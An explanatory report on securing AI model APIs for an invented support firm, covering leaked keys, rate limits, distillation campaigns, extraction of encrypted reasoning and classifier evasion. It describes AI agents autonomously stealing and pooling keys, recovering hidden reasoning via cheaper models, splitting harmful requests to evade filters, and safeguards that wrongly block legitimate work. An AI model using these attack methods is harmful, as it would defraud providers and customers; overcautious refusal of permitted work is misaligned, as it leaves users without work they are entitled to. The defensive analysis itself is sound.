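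Coding assistants create a new way for secrets such as passwords to leak, through their settings files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks before running a command, and a developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The assistant then saves the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Scanners often miss these secrets because they search for text formatted like a key, and a password typed into a command may look like an ordinary word.

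Attackers can use a leaked secret within minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source tool that directs AI agents through an attack, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in. In one case, the agent found a secret, signed in as the application and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. This took five minutes from the start of the search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later.

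The five minutes come from a single case, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that they aren't an average. The count also starts when the search began, so the secret may have been public for much longer. Still, the firm can't rely on an engineer to notice a leak and revoke the key in time. It needs to keep keys out of the code and limit what a leaked key can do.

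The firm's programs can fetch their keys from a secrets manager, a protected store that checks which program is requesting them. If a key still leaks, the firm should revoke it before cleaning up the code, because Git, which tracks changes to code, keeps the old versions. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a test repository and pointed the ARTEX agent at it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, including a key that the developers had removed in the next change. The AI model behind the agent declined to use the credentials, but attackers can run ARTEX on models whose safeguards have been removed.

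Even Microsoft seems to have been slow to revoke stolen credentials. In mid-May 2026, someone used a set of them to publish malicious packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials, and about a month later the same attacker seems to have used them to compromise 73 of its code repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026).

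The firm can also use fake keys to detect thieves searching for real ones. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake cloud credentials in files on decoy servers. The credentials gave access to nothing, but any attempt to use them triggered an alert. If the firm left a similar key in its own code, an alert would almost certainly mean that someone had been reading its files, since no legitimate program would use the key.

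### Expiring credentials and narrow permissions

An ordinary API key works until someone revokes it. A short-lived token does the same job but expires, perhaps after 15 minutes, and the program has to prove its identity again to get another. With a managed identity, the cloud host recognizes the program and supplies its tokens automatically, so developers have no permanent key to store.

| Credential | What a thief gets | Main drawback | Use at the invented firm |
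|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Access until someone revokes the key | Easy to leak and forget | Shops whose software supports nothing else |
| Short-lived token | Access until the token expires | Both sides need software to renew it | Larger shops, and the provider if it accepts tokens |
| Managed identity | A short-lived token, with no permanent key behind it | Only works with services that support it | The gateway's access to the firm's own databases and logs |

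Expiring credentials mostly solve the problem of keys in published code, because the token has usually expired by the time anyone finds it. They help much less against malicious software on the server, which can steal a fresh token or keep requesting new ones. A 15-minute token would also have lasted long enough for the five-minute theft. The firm therefore needs to limit what each credential can do as well as how long it lasts.

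Each shop should have its own key, which only the firm's gateway accepts. The kettle shop should keep its key on its own server, never in the code of its help window, because any visitor can read the code a web page sends to their browser.

The shop's key also needs a narrow scope, meaning a short list of the actions it permits. It should let its holder send messages to the assistant and check the shop's usage, but not create more keys, change the refund cap or read another shop's logs. The firm can also accept the key only from the addresses of the shop's servers, so that a thief elsewhere can't use it. A later section covers what the assistant itself may do with its tools.

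A case from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, shows why these limits are useful. Attackers obtained an access token that covered a whole account and had no address restrictions or rate limits, according to the Columbus Post. They made about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm whether any succeeded. A token restricted to the customer's build servers would not have worked from the attackers' machines.

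Test keys need the same care, because companies tend to treat them as harmless. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an attacker who found working test credentials in public storage and used them to take over 19 identities in the victim's AWS account, call AI models at the victim's expense and start expensive servers for training models. The firm should create its test keys in a separate account with a tiny budget and no real orders.

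Misuse of staff accounts can do the most damage. The NSA recommends separating administrators from ordinary users and requiring administrators to use multifactor authentication and dedicated workstations. Passwords alone would be a poor defense. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a group that guessed passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts, making up to 2,900 failed attempts a minute. The group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing its target.

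### Rate limits and spending caps

The gateway has to limit how fast each key can send requests, without blocking a shop that gets a sudden rush of customers. A common method is the token bucket. Here a token is a permit to send one request, not a login token or a unit of text. Each key has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and the gateway refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

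In t seconds, a caller can use at most the b permits in the bucket at the start plus the rt permits that arrive during that time, so at most b + rt requests can pass. If b = 100 and r = 5, a caller can send 100 requests at once and no more than 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 in a minute. After the initial burst, the caller can keep sending 300 a minute indefinitely.

The rate limit is generous for a firm that averages 2,500 requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. A thief could send 432,100 requests in a day without exceeding it. Rate limits protect the servers from sudden load, but the firm also needs a daily cap to control the bill.

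Suppose a thief steals a shop's key and sends 1,000 requests a minute at $0.02 each. Without limits, this costs $20 a minute, or $28,800 a day. A daily cap of $500 limits the loss, but the thief reaches it in 25 minutes. Adding the token bucket extends this to about 83 minutes, which gives staff more time to act on an alert.

The firm should cap both requests and spending. The cap of 10,000 requests a day suggested earlier would stop this thief after $200. But the Jet Night thief's requests cost about $2 each, so the same cap would allow about $20,000 of spending a day. The $500 cap would stop that thief after about 250 requests. An average shop spends about $50 a day at $0.02 a request, so $500 also leaves plenty of room for a busy day.

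Setting the cap on the firm's own account with the provider is much harder. The 200 shops together spend about $10,000 on a normal day, so the cap has to be higher, perhaps $15,000. If a thief used the firm's key to spend $20 a minute on top of steady normal traffic, the account would reach the cap in a little over nine hours. By then the thief would have spent about $11,000, and all 200 shops would lose the assistant for the rest of the day. The firm should therefore set an alert on hourly spending that triggers well before the account reaches the cap. It can also ask the provider to accept its key only from the gateway's address.

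Spending caps only work if the gateway checks them before it forwards a request. If the firm waits for the provider's billing report, which may arrive hours later, a thief can spend far more than the cap before anyone sees the total.

### The market for stolen access

A cap limits each victim's loss but may not slow the attacker much, because thieves can get around it by stealing more keys. ARTEX lets its user pool keys from several providers and switches to another when one hits its quota or rate limit, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*.

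In one such campaign, agents running on ARTEX spent about a month from October 3, 2026 searching for exposed AI applications, taking their keys, testing them and adding the working ones to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The pooled keys paid for the AI models that ran the search. The operators told the agents to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach, and to favor businesses over personal projects. Amazon learned this because the agents included their working notes in requests to its decoys. The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers hadn't necessarily broken into all of them.

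Other thieves sell access to the accounts they steal, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that buyers use it through chatbot services that don't filter requests. It cites Sysdig's finding that one expensive model, Claude 3 Opus, could cost victims close to $100,000 a day. Before using a stolen AWS account, these thieves check whether the victim is logging its model requests, and they go ahead if it isn't. The firm should therefore turn on this logging in all its cloud accounts, including those where it doesn't use AI.

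Microsoft took one such group to court. In late July 2024, it noticed that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit content, and found that the keys were stolen. In December it sued ten people outside the US, accusing them of using the stolen access to run a hacking service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A lawsuit may shut down a seller and discourage others, but this one came about five months after the discovery, so customers need caps and quick revocation to limit their losses.

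### Checking customers, and tiered access

A key doesn't show who is using it, so the firm should check each business before issuing one. For a small shop, it can confirm that the business exists, that it controls the web address where the help window will run, and that the payment account is in its name. These checks cost little and make it harder to open fake accounts in bulk.

These measures won't stop a determined group. Every week, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts it links to attempts to copy its models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The next section covers these attempts and the networks of accounts behind them.

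With tiered access, providers can give the public a restricted version of a model and reserve its most dangerous abilities for vetted users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both give selected defenders more cybersecurity capability than the public gets.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra widely but restrict its advanced cybersecurity work, first to a small group of testers and then to members of a program called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

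Training the model to refuse is not enough on its own. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of the rest. Vetting users also limits who can make such requests.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't list what applicants must show. A useful review would have to establish at least who they are, which systems they have the owners' permission to test, and how they will protect the account. A thief who stole a vetted researcher's login would get abilities that an ordinary key doesn't provide, so vetted users need stronger sign-in and shorter-lived credentials than everyone else.

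Tiered access also hurts honest users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A security team without access has to look for flaws with weaker tools, while attackers use whatever models they can find or steal. Small companies are likely to suffer most because they have fewer contacts at the provider and less time for applications. Providers could reduce the harm by explaining refusals and offering a quick appeal. Still, starting with a small group seems right given what Astra can do.

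The restrictions can affect companies that don't work in security. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might wrongly stop ordinary work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. If the invented firm used such a model and the safeguards wrongly stopped one request in a thousand, 500 shoppers a day would get no answer. The firm would need to pass those conversations to a person or another model.

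### What resellers and cloud partners have to check

In this invented example, the provider sees only the firm's account and not the kettle shop, so only the firm can check who the shops are. The same applies to cloud companies that sell access to a provider's model, and to aggregators that offer many models through one API.

A reseller should therefore check its customers at least as carefully as the provider would. It should know which business is behind each key, give each customer its own key and cap, and keep records linking every request to a customer. The contract should also prohibit customers from reselling access, or require them to make the same checks on their own buyers, so that the reseller doesn't unknowingly supply another reseller that skips those checks.

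The provider also needs a way to tell the firm's customers apart. The firm can give each shop a fixed code that doesn't reveal its name, and attach that code to each of the shop's requests. If the provider sees abuse, it can report the code, and the firm can cut off that shop. Without the code, the provider may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and suspending the firm's whole account. Suspension is a serious risk for resellers because when OpenAI confirms a case of copying, it acts against the whole network of accounts involved.

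Cloud companies can do more than other resellers because they control the default settings. They could log model requests unless the customer turns logging off, and start new accounts with low spending limits. They could also require a fresh sign-in before anyone turns on AI services in an account that has never used them, which would hinder thieves using stolen keys.

Resellers earn money from every request, including a thief's, at least until the victim disputes the bill, so they have less reason than the victim to stop suspicious traffic. A contract can correct this by making the reseller pay for any misuse that continues after someone reports it. The invented firm should want that term from its provider and expect the shops to want it from the firm. For example, the firm could promise to disable a stolen key within 15 minutes of a shop's report and to pay for any requests after that.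 If the engineer on call slept through the report and the thief's requests cost $20 a minute, the firm would owe $20 for each minute past the deadline, up to the shop's $500 cap.

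## Keeping the interface from giving the model away

Even a legitimate paying customer can take things the provider never meant to sell, because ordinary requests can leak a model's parameters, skills and hidden reasoning. The parameter leak was small, and providers have mostly dealt with it. Copying a model's skills is much harder to prevent because it requires only the answers that every customer gets.

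### Working out parameters from output scores

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It first condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, which is a list of h numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

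An attacker can work out h from this difference in length. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden vector (1, 2) produces the scores 1, 2, 3, 0, and the vector (3, 1) produces 3, 1, 4, 5. A third vector, (5, 0), produces 5, 0, 5, 10, which is twice the second list minus the first. Every other list of scores is a mixture of the first two in the same way. The rank of a collection of lists is the size of the largest group in which no list is a mixture of the others, and here it never exceeds 2, however many requests the attacker sends.

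Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They sent many different prompts, collected the scores and looked for the point where the rank stopped rising. Rounding errors blur that point, so they located it by a sharp drop in how much each extra dimension contributed. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also recovers W, but with its columns mixed by an unknown h × h matrix.

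Commercial APIs didn't return complete lists of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. By combining these features, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finding the hidden size of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost about $2,000. They didn't extract it, to keep the weights secure.

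OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense in the paper is to stop customers from using the two features in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Another is to replace the adjustable settings with a list of forbidden tokens. Both defenses limit honest developers, who use these settings to control the form of a model's answers.

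The practical damage was small. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer, saw no obvious way to extend the method to the others, and found no immediate use for the layer they had. But the hidden size gives a rival a rough idea of how big the model is. The invented kettle shop has no use for token scores, so its gateway should return only the text of the answer and reject any request for them.

### Copying a model by collecting its answers

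Someone can copy a model's skills without obtaining its parameters. One way to do this is distillation, which the policy researcher Toner (2026) described in Senate testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

Developers often distill models with permission. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Distillation becomes adversarial when the copier has no permission. The leading US companies forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, so Toner describes doing so as a contractual violation.

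The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes several ways to collect material for copying a model. A copier can ask hard questions and save the answers, have the model criticize and improve another model's reasoning, or ask it to grade answers and explain its criteria. Honest developers do all of these things too, so a provider often can't identify a copier from a single request.

Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to those in a real campaign, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

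Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three distillation campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it collected unusually valuable material. Its staff had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores that can guide another model's training. They also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

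In September 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of campaign in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot also kept some of the conversations and used them to train a reasoning model, according to Anthropic's account in Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026).

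This is harder to spot from the prompts because Moonshot's customers supplied real questions on all kinds of subjects, so Moonshot didn't have to invent thousands of similar ones. A classifier that looked for repetitive prompts could have missed the customers' questions.

On July 24 and 25, 2026, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. It then found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users and had shut down the whole campaign by July 28, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of these attempts succeeded.

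### Why limits on each account don't work

Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies against Claude, reported February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | About 667 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude, ten days, reported September 2026 | 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Extraction attempts against OpenAI, July 24–25, 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

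An average shop at the invented firm sends 2,500 requests a day. The average account in the February campaigns sent about a quarter of that number in total. The average account in the July campaign sent two requests a day, so a daily limit low enough to stop it would also have stopped nearly every honest customer.

The averages hide some variation. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each, and limits might have slowed some of those accounts down. The falling numbers in the table show that copiers can spread their work as thinly as they need to, though they don't establish a trend, since the campaigns had different aims and lengths. One proxy service Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned.

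The provider therefore has to find accounts that belong together and judge their combined traffic. It can link two accounts if they share a payment method, connect from the same addresses, send prompts built from the same template or become active at the same times. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a prompt template with C, all three go into one group. Four thousand accounts that send four requests each look harmless individually, but together they have sent 16,000 requests for the same thing in two days. Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts.

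A single link is weak evidence, because students at one university may share a network address and thousands of developers may copy the same prompt from a tutorial. It seems sensible to require two or three independent links before acting, and to have a person review large groups before banning them.

The invented firm has its own reason to worry about this, because its traffic looks a little like a distillation campaign to the provider. It sends 500,000 requests a day, all beginning with the same system instructions and on the same narrow subject. The content sets it apart, because refund conversations about kettles are of little use for training an advanced model. The firm should tell the provider what its product does before it sends traffic on this scale. The code it attaches to each shop's requests will also help.

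Unusual use of a single account is still worth watching for. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, their advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company. They report that copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers, and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

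Providers also run classifiers on requests. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who are scoring its models' responses, trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. A classifier like this is most useful for choosing which accounts to examine, because blocking every request to grade an essay, for example, would mostly affect teachers.

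### How encrypted reasoning leaked

Providers hide a model's intermediate reasoning because another model can be trained to imitate each step. But the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and storing it for every customer is expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google solved this by encrypting the reasoning so the customer can't read it, then sending it to the customer's software, which stores it and returns it with the next request.

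In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found that these records were often wrongly accepted in other conversations, under other customers' accounts, or by other models from the same provider. Some cheaper models lacked the leading models' extensive training in refusing to reveal their reasoning, so the researchers could get a cheaper model to read a leading model's record and write out its contents. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the provider's own system decrypted the record.

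They couldn't compare the recovered text with the original reasoning, which only the providers have, so they compared lengths. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text was usually about as long as the reasoning the provider had billed for, which suggests that the cheaper models were copying the reasoning rather than summarizing or inventing it. They estimated that recovering 10,000 records would cost about $720 at standard prices.

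The flaw also exposed customers' secrets. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and many didn't realize what the encrypted records contained. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions and decoded 315,320 records. About 5% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The sessions from real users, rather than tests with made-up people, contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the secrets appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. This often happened when someone asked the model to clean up a log before publishing it. The model listed the secrets it had to remove, and the list stayed in its hidden reasoning.

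The hypothetical firm could make the same mistake when it sends a log to a shop or an outside investigator. It should delete the encrypted records before sending the log, because it can't check what is in them.

The cryptographer Matthew Green told providers in May 2026 that the records were interchangeable, but according to Green, they didn't accept that this had security implications. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and reported the results privately. By the time they published in August, their attacks no longer worked.

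Meanwhile, copiers were using similar methods. In OpenAI's July campaign, some operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they broke no encryption and got into no database, which is true but not very reassuring, since they were trying to get the reasoning without doing either. Anthropic accused Moonshot of saving Claude's records and having Claude turn them back into readable reasoning in new sessions. If the providers had acted on Green's report in May, they might have stopped some of this.

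### Tying each record to its conversation

The obvious repair is to make a record useless outside the place it came from. Along with each record, the provider can produce a short tag:

tag = MAC(secret key, record, account, model, conversation so far)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a calculation that only someone with the secret key can do. When the record comes back, the provider repeats the calculation using the account, model and conversation in the new request. If any of them has changed, the result won't match the original and the provider rejects the record.

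Tying the record to the account alone would protect the developers who published their logs, since a stranger could no longer use their records. It wouldn't stop a copier who pays for the leading model, saves the records and replays them from the same account. To stop that, the provider has to tie the record to the model and the conversation as well.

This makes some ordinary features harder to offer. A customer may want to switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation, or shorten a long one to save money, and either change would invalidate the tag. The provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number, but it would then have to pay for the storage.

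OpenAI has adopted much of this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the API for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' records. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse extraction requests and uses classifiers on both requests and answers.

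OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of this, in which six AI models attacked the system and adapted their methods to its responses. The attackers' average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Their average success rate at getting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

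If all 16,000 requests in the July campaign had aimed at earlier reasoning and succeeded at the rates in the test, the copiers would have recovered 8,640 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. But OpenAI designed both the defenses and the test, and people with months to work on it may find methods that its six attacking models didn't. OpenAI also changed the model and several safeguards together, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

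The current-request figure will probably be harder to reduce. A model has to be able to read its own reasoning, so a caller always has some chance of persuading the model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden".

### Whether hiding the reasoning prevents copying

Most providers show customers a short summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether this stops someone from copying the model.

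The researchers first summarized the public reasoning of a weaker model. They used these examples to train another model to expand a question, a summary and an answer into a full line of reasoning. They then gave this model the summaries and answers from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and trained small student models on the reasoning it produced. That reasoning only had to be good enough for the students to learn from, even if it didn't match what GPT-5.4 mini had really done.

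After training on the reconstructed reasoning, a student model based on Llama-3.1-8B solved 52.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style math questions. An identical student trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers solved 16.4%.

That comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because training on bare answers can make a student worse. In a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model based on Qwen solved 71.2% of the same problems before any training and 61.0% after training on another model's answers. After training on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, the Qwen student reached 76.0%, only about five points above its starting score. These students are also tiny compared with the models of the companies accused of distillation. Still, summaries clearly reveal more than providers would like.

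OpenAI studied the same question with its own models. It trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on the answers, summaries and tool use that a customer sees. After this first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

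OpenAI then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. According to OKDiario, the copy with the exact reasoning was then ahead only with the most computing power tested, and fell behind the other copy with less.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much dangerous skill a copier can transfer. The first result supports this, but the second suggests that the benefit may be smaller against companies that can afford a lot of further training, which are the ones providers worry about most. Hiding the reasoning is still worthwhile because it makes copying more expensive and the result less certain, but even a provider that hides it perfectly will have to watch who is collecting the answers.

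### Giving copiers worse answers

If a provider can't stop someone from collecting its model's answers, it can try to make them bad for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presents one method. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the method shifts those choices so that the reasoning still leads to the right answer but harms a student model trained on it.

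In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker reported that altering the teacher's reasoning cut the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher solved 80% of the problems either way. Most of the altered text looked normal, but some of it was strange, such as fragments of computer code in problems about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a copier could get around the method by filtering out such text.

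The three US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, but some suspects will be innocent. Suppose copiers run 5,000 of a provider's million accounts, and its detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The provider would then send altered answers to 4,500 copiers' accounts and 9,950 honest customers' accounts.

Those customers might never find out. If the invented firm's assistant began to add odd phrases to its messages or misjudge refunds, the firm would look for the fault in its own instructions or code. The copiers are better placed to notice because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they already use sophisticated quality checks to detect this kind of defense. The method could therefore harm customers more than copiers.

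Unlike a ban, altered answers don't warn the copier, who would otherwise open new accounts. A provider can reasonably use them on a group of accounts that investigators have already linked with strong evidence, but a flag from a single classifier isn't enough. In doubtful cases, the provider should ask the customer to verify its identity or explain its use, which an honest business can do in a day but a network of 5,000 fake ones would find hard. Customers should also ask for a contract term that bars the provider from deliberately degrading their answers without telling them.

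### The accusations and the replies

Google has also complained of distillation, including one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5.

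Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before the detailed accusations in September. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the agencies on September 9, rejecting their claims as having no factual or legal basis and describing distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet.

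Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, because the evidence is mostly in the providers' private logs. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It matched some of these details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI was less specific. It linked a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot but acknowledged that others may have been involved. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

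The agencies' advisory contains at least one error. It says that, to train R1 and V3, DeepSeek distilled models between late 2024 and mid-2025 that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other details, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

Some independent evidence also suggests that Kimi K3 may have been trained on Claude's outputs. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi's reasoning with a few words of Claude's, its style shifted toward Claude's, and in some cases its answer was almost identical to Claude's. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't show how Moonshot got the outputs.

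The ministry is right that distillation is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher at the nonprofit lab Ai2 writes that Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come largely from Chinese open ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally do it. The complaining companies have also used other people's work without permission. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

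This is a good argument against treating every case of distillation as theft, but a much weaker defense of the conduct in these reports. A company that learns from an open model under a permissive license doesn't need thousands of fake accounts. If Anthropic is right about the relay, Moonshot also sent its customers' messages to another company without telling those customers, which would be wrong even if nobody had trained a model.

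The providers also argue that copying is a safety risk, because a student may acquire its teacher's skill at finding software flaws without the training and filters that stop the teacher from helping criminals. OpenAI's study gives this some support, since its students learned from harmless coding and defensive work and were then tested on cybersecurity skills. The argument also suits companies that want fewer competitors, and it applies to any capable model with weak safeguards, even if its developer copied no one.

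### Conversations that someone else has already had

These defenses do little against a copier who never contacts the provider. Many conversations with leading models are already public. A copier can download them, or buy private ones from a reseller or an app developer that keeps its customers' logs, and the provider will see no unusual traffic. Panfilov and colleagues make this point about the published records they collected, which the leading model had produced for other users long before. There seem to be no reliable figures on how much of this material copiers buy.

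Tying records to accounts makes the encrypted reasoning in a purchased log unreadable to the buyer. But the buyer can still read the visible answers and summaries, and Zhang and colleagues show that a buyer can train a model on those.

Anyone who bought the invented firm's logs would get a lot of data. At 500,000 requests a day, the firm collects 16 million exchanges in 32 days, as many as all three companies in Anthropic's February report collected together. Most concern late parcels and broken kettles, so they would interest someone building a rival support assistant more than someone building a leading model. The firm should still keep the logs no longer than necessary, restrict who can export them in bulk, and forbid its shops and suppliers to sell them. An alert on any export of more than, say, 10,000 conversations would be easy to add, because the staff who answer complaints rarely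 need more than a few at a time.

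## Screening requests and answers

A caller with a valid key and ordinary traffic can still ask for something harmful, so companies also check the content of requests and answers. They mostly use classifiers, models that label text, for example as harmful or harmless. Providers' classifiers mainly target help with weapons or cyberattacks, and some target distillation. The invented firm worries more about shoppers who talk the assistant into giving them undeserved refunds or other people's records, so it will probably need its own filter.

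### Where a filter can sit

| Position | Delay | Computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Holds up the start of every answer | One pass over the request | Misses harm that only appears in the answer |
| On the model's internal activity | Almost none | Almost none | Only the company running the model can use it |
| On the answer as it streams | Little, if the filter keeps pace | Runs throughout the answer | Misses coded answers unless it also reads the request |
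| After the answer | The length of the check, if the user has to wait | One pass over the whole exchange | Comes too late if the user doesn't wait |

A filter that checks only the request or only the answer is easier to evade than one that checks both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe testers who split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless text, and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model use harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless without the question.

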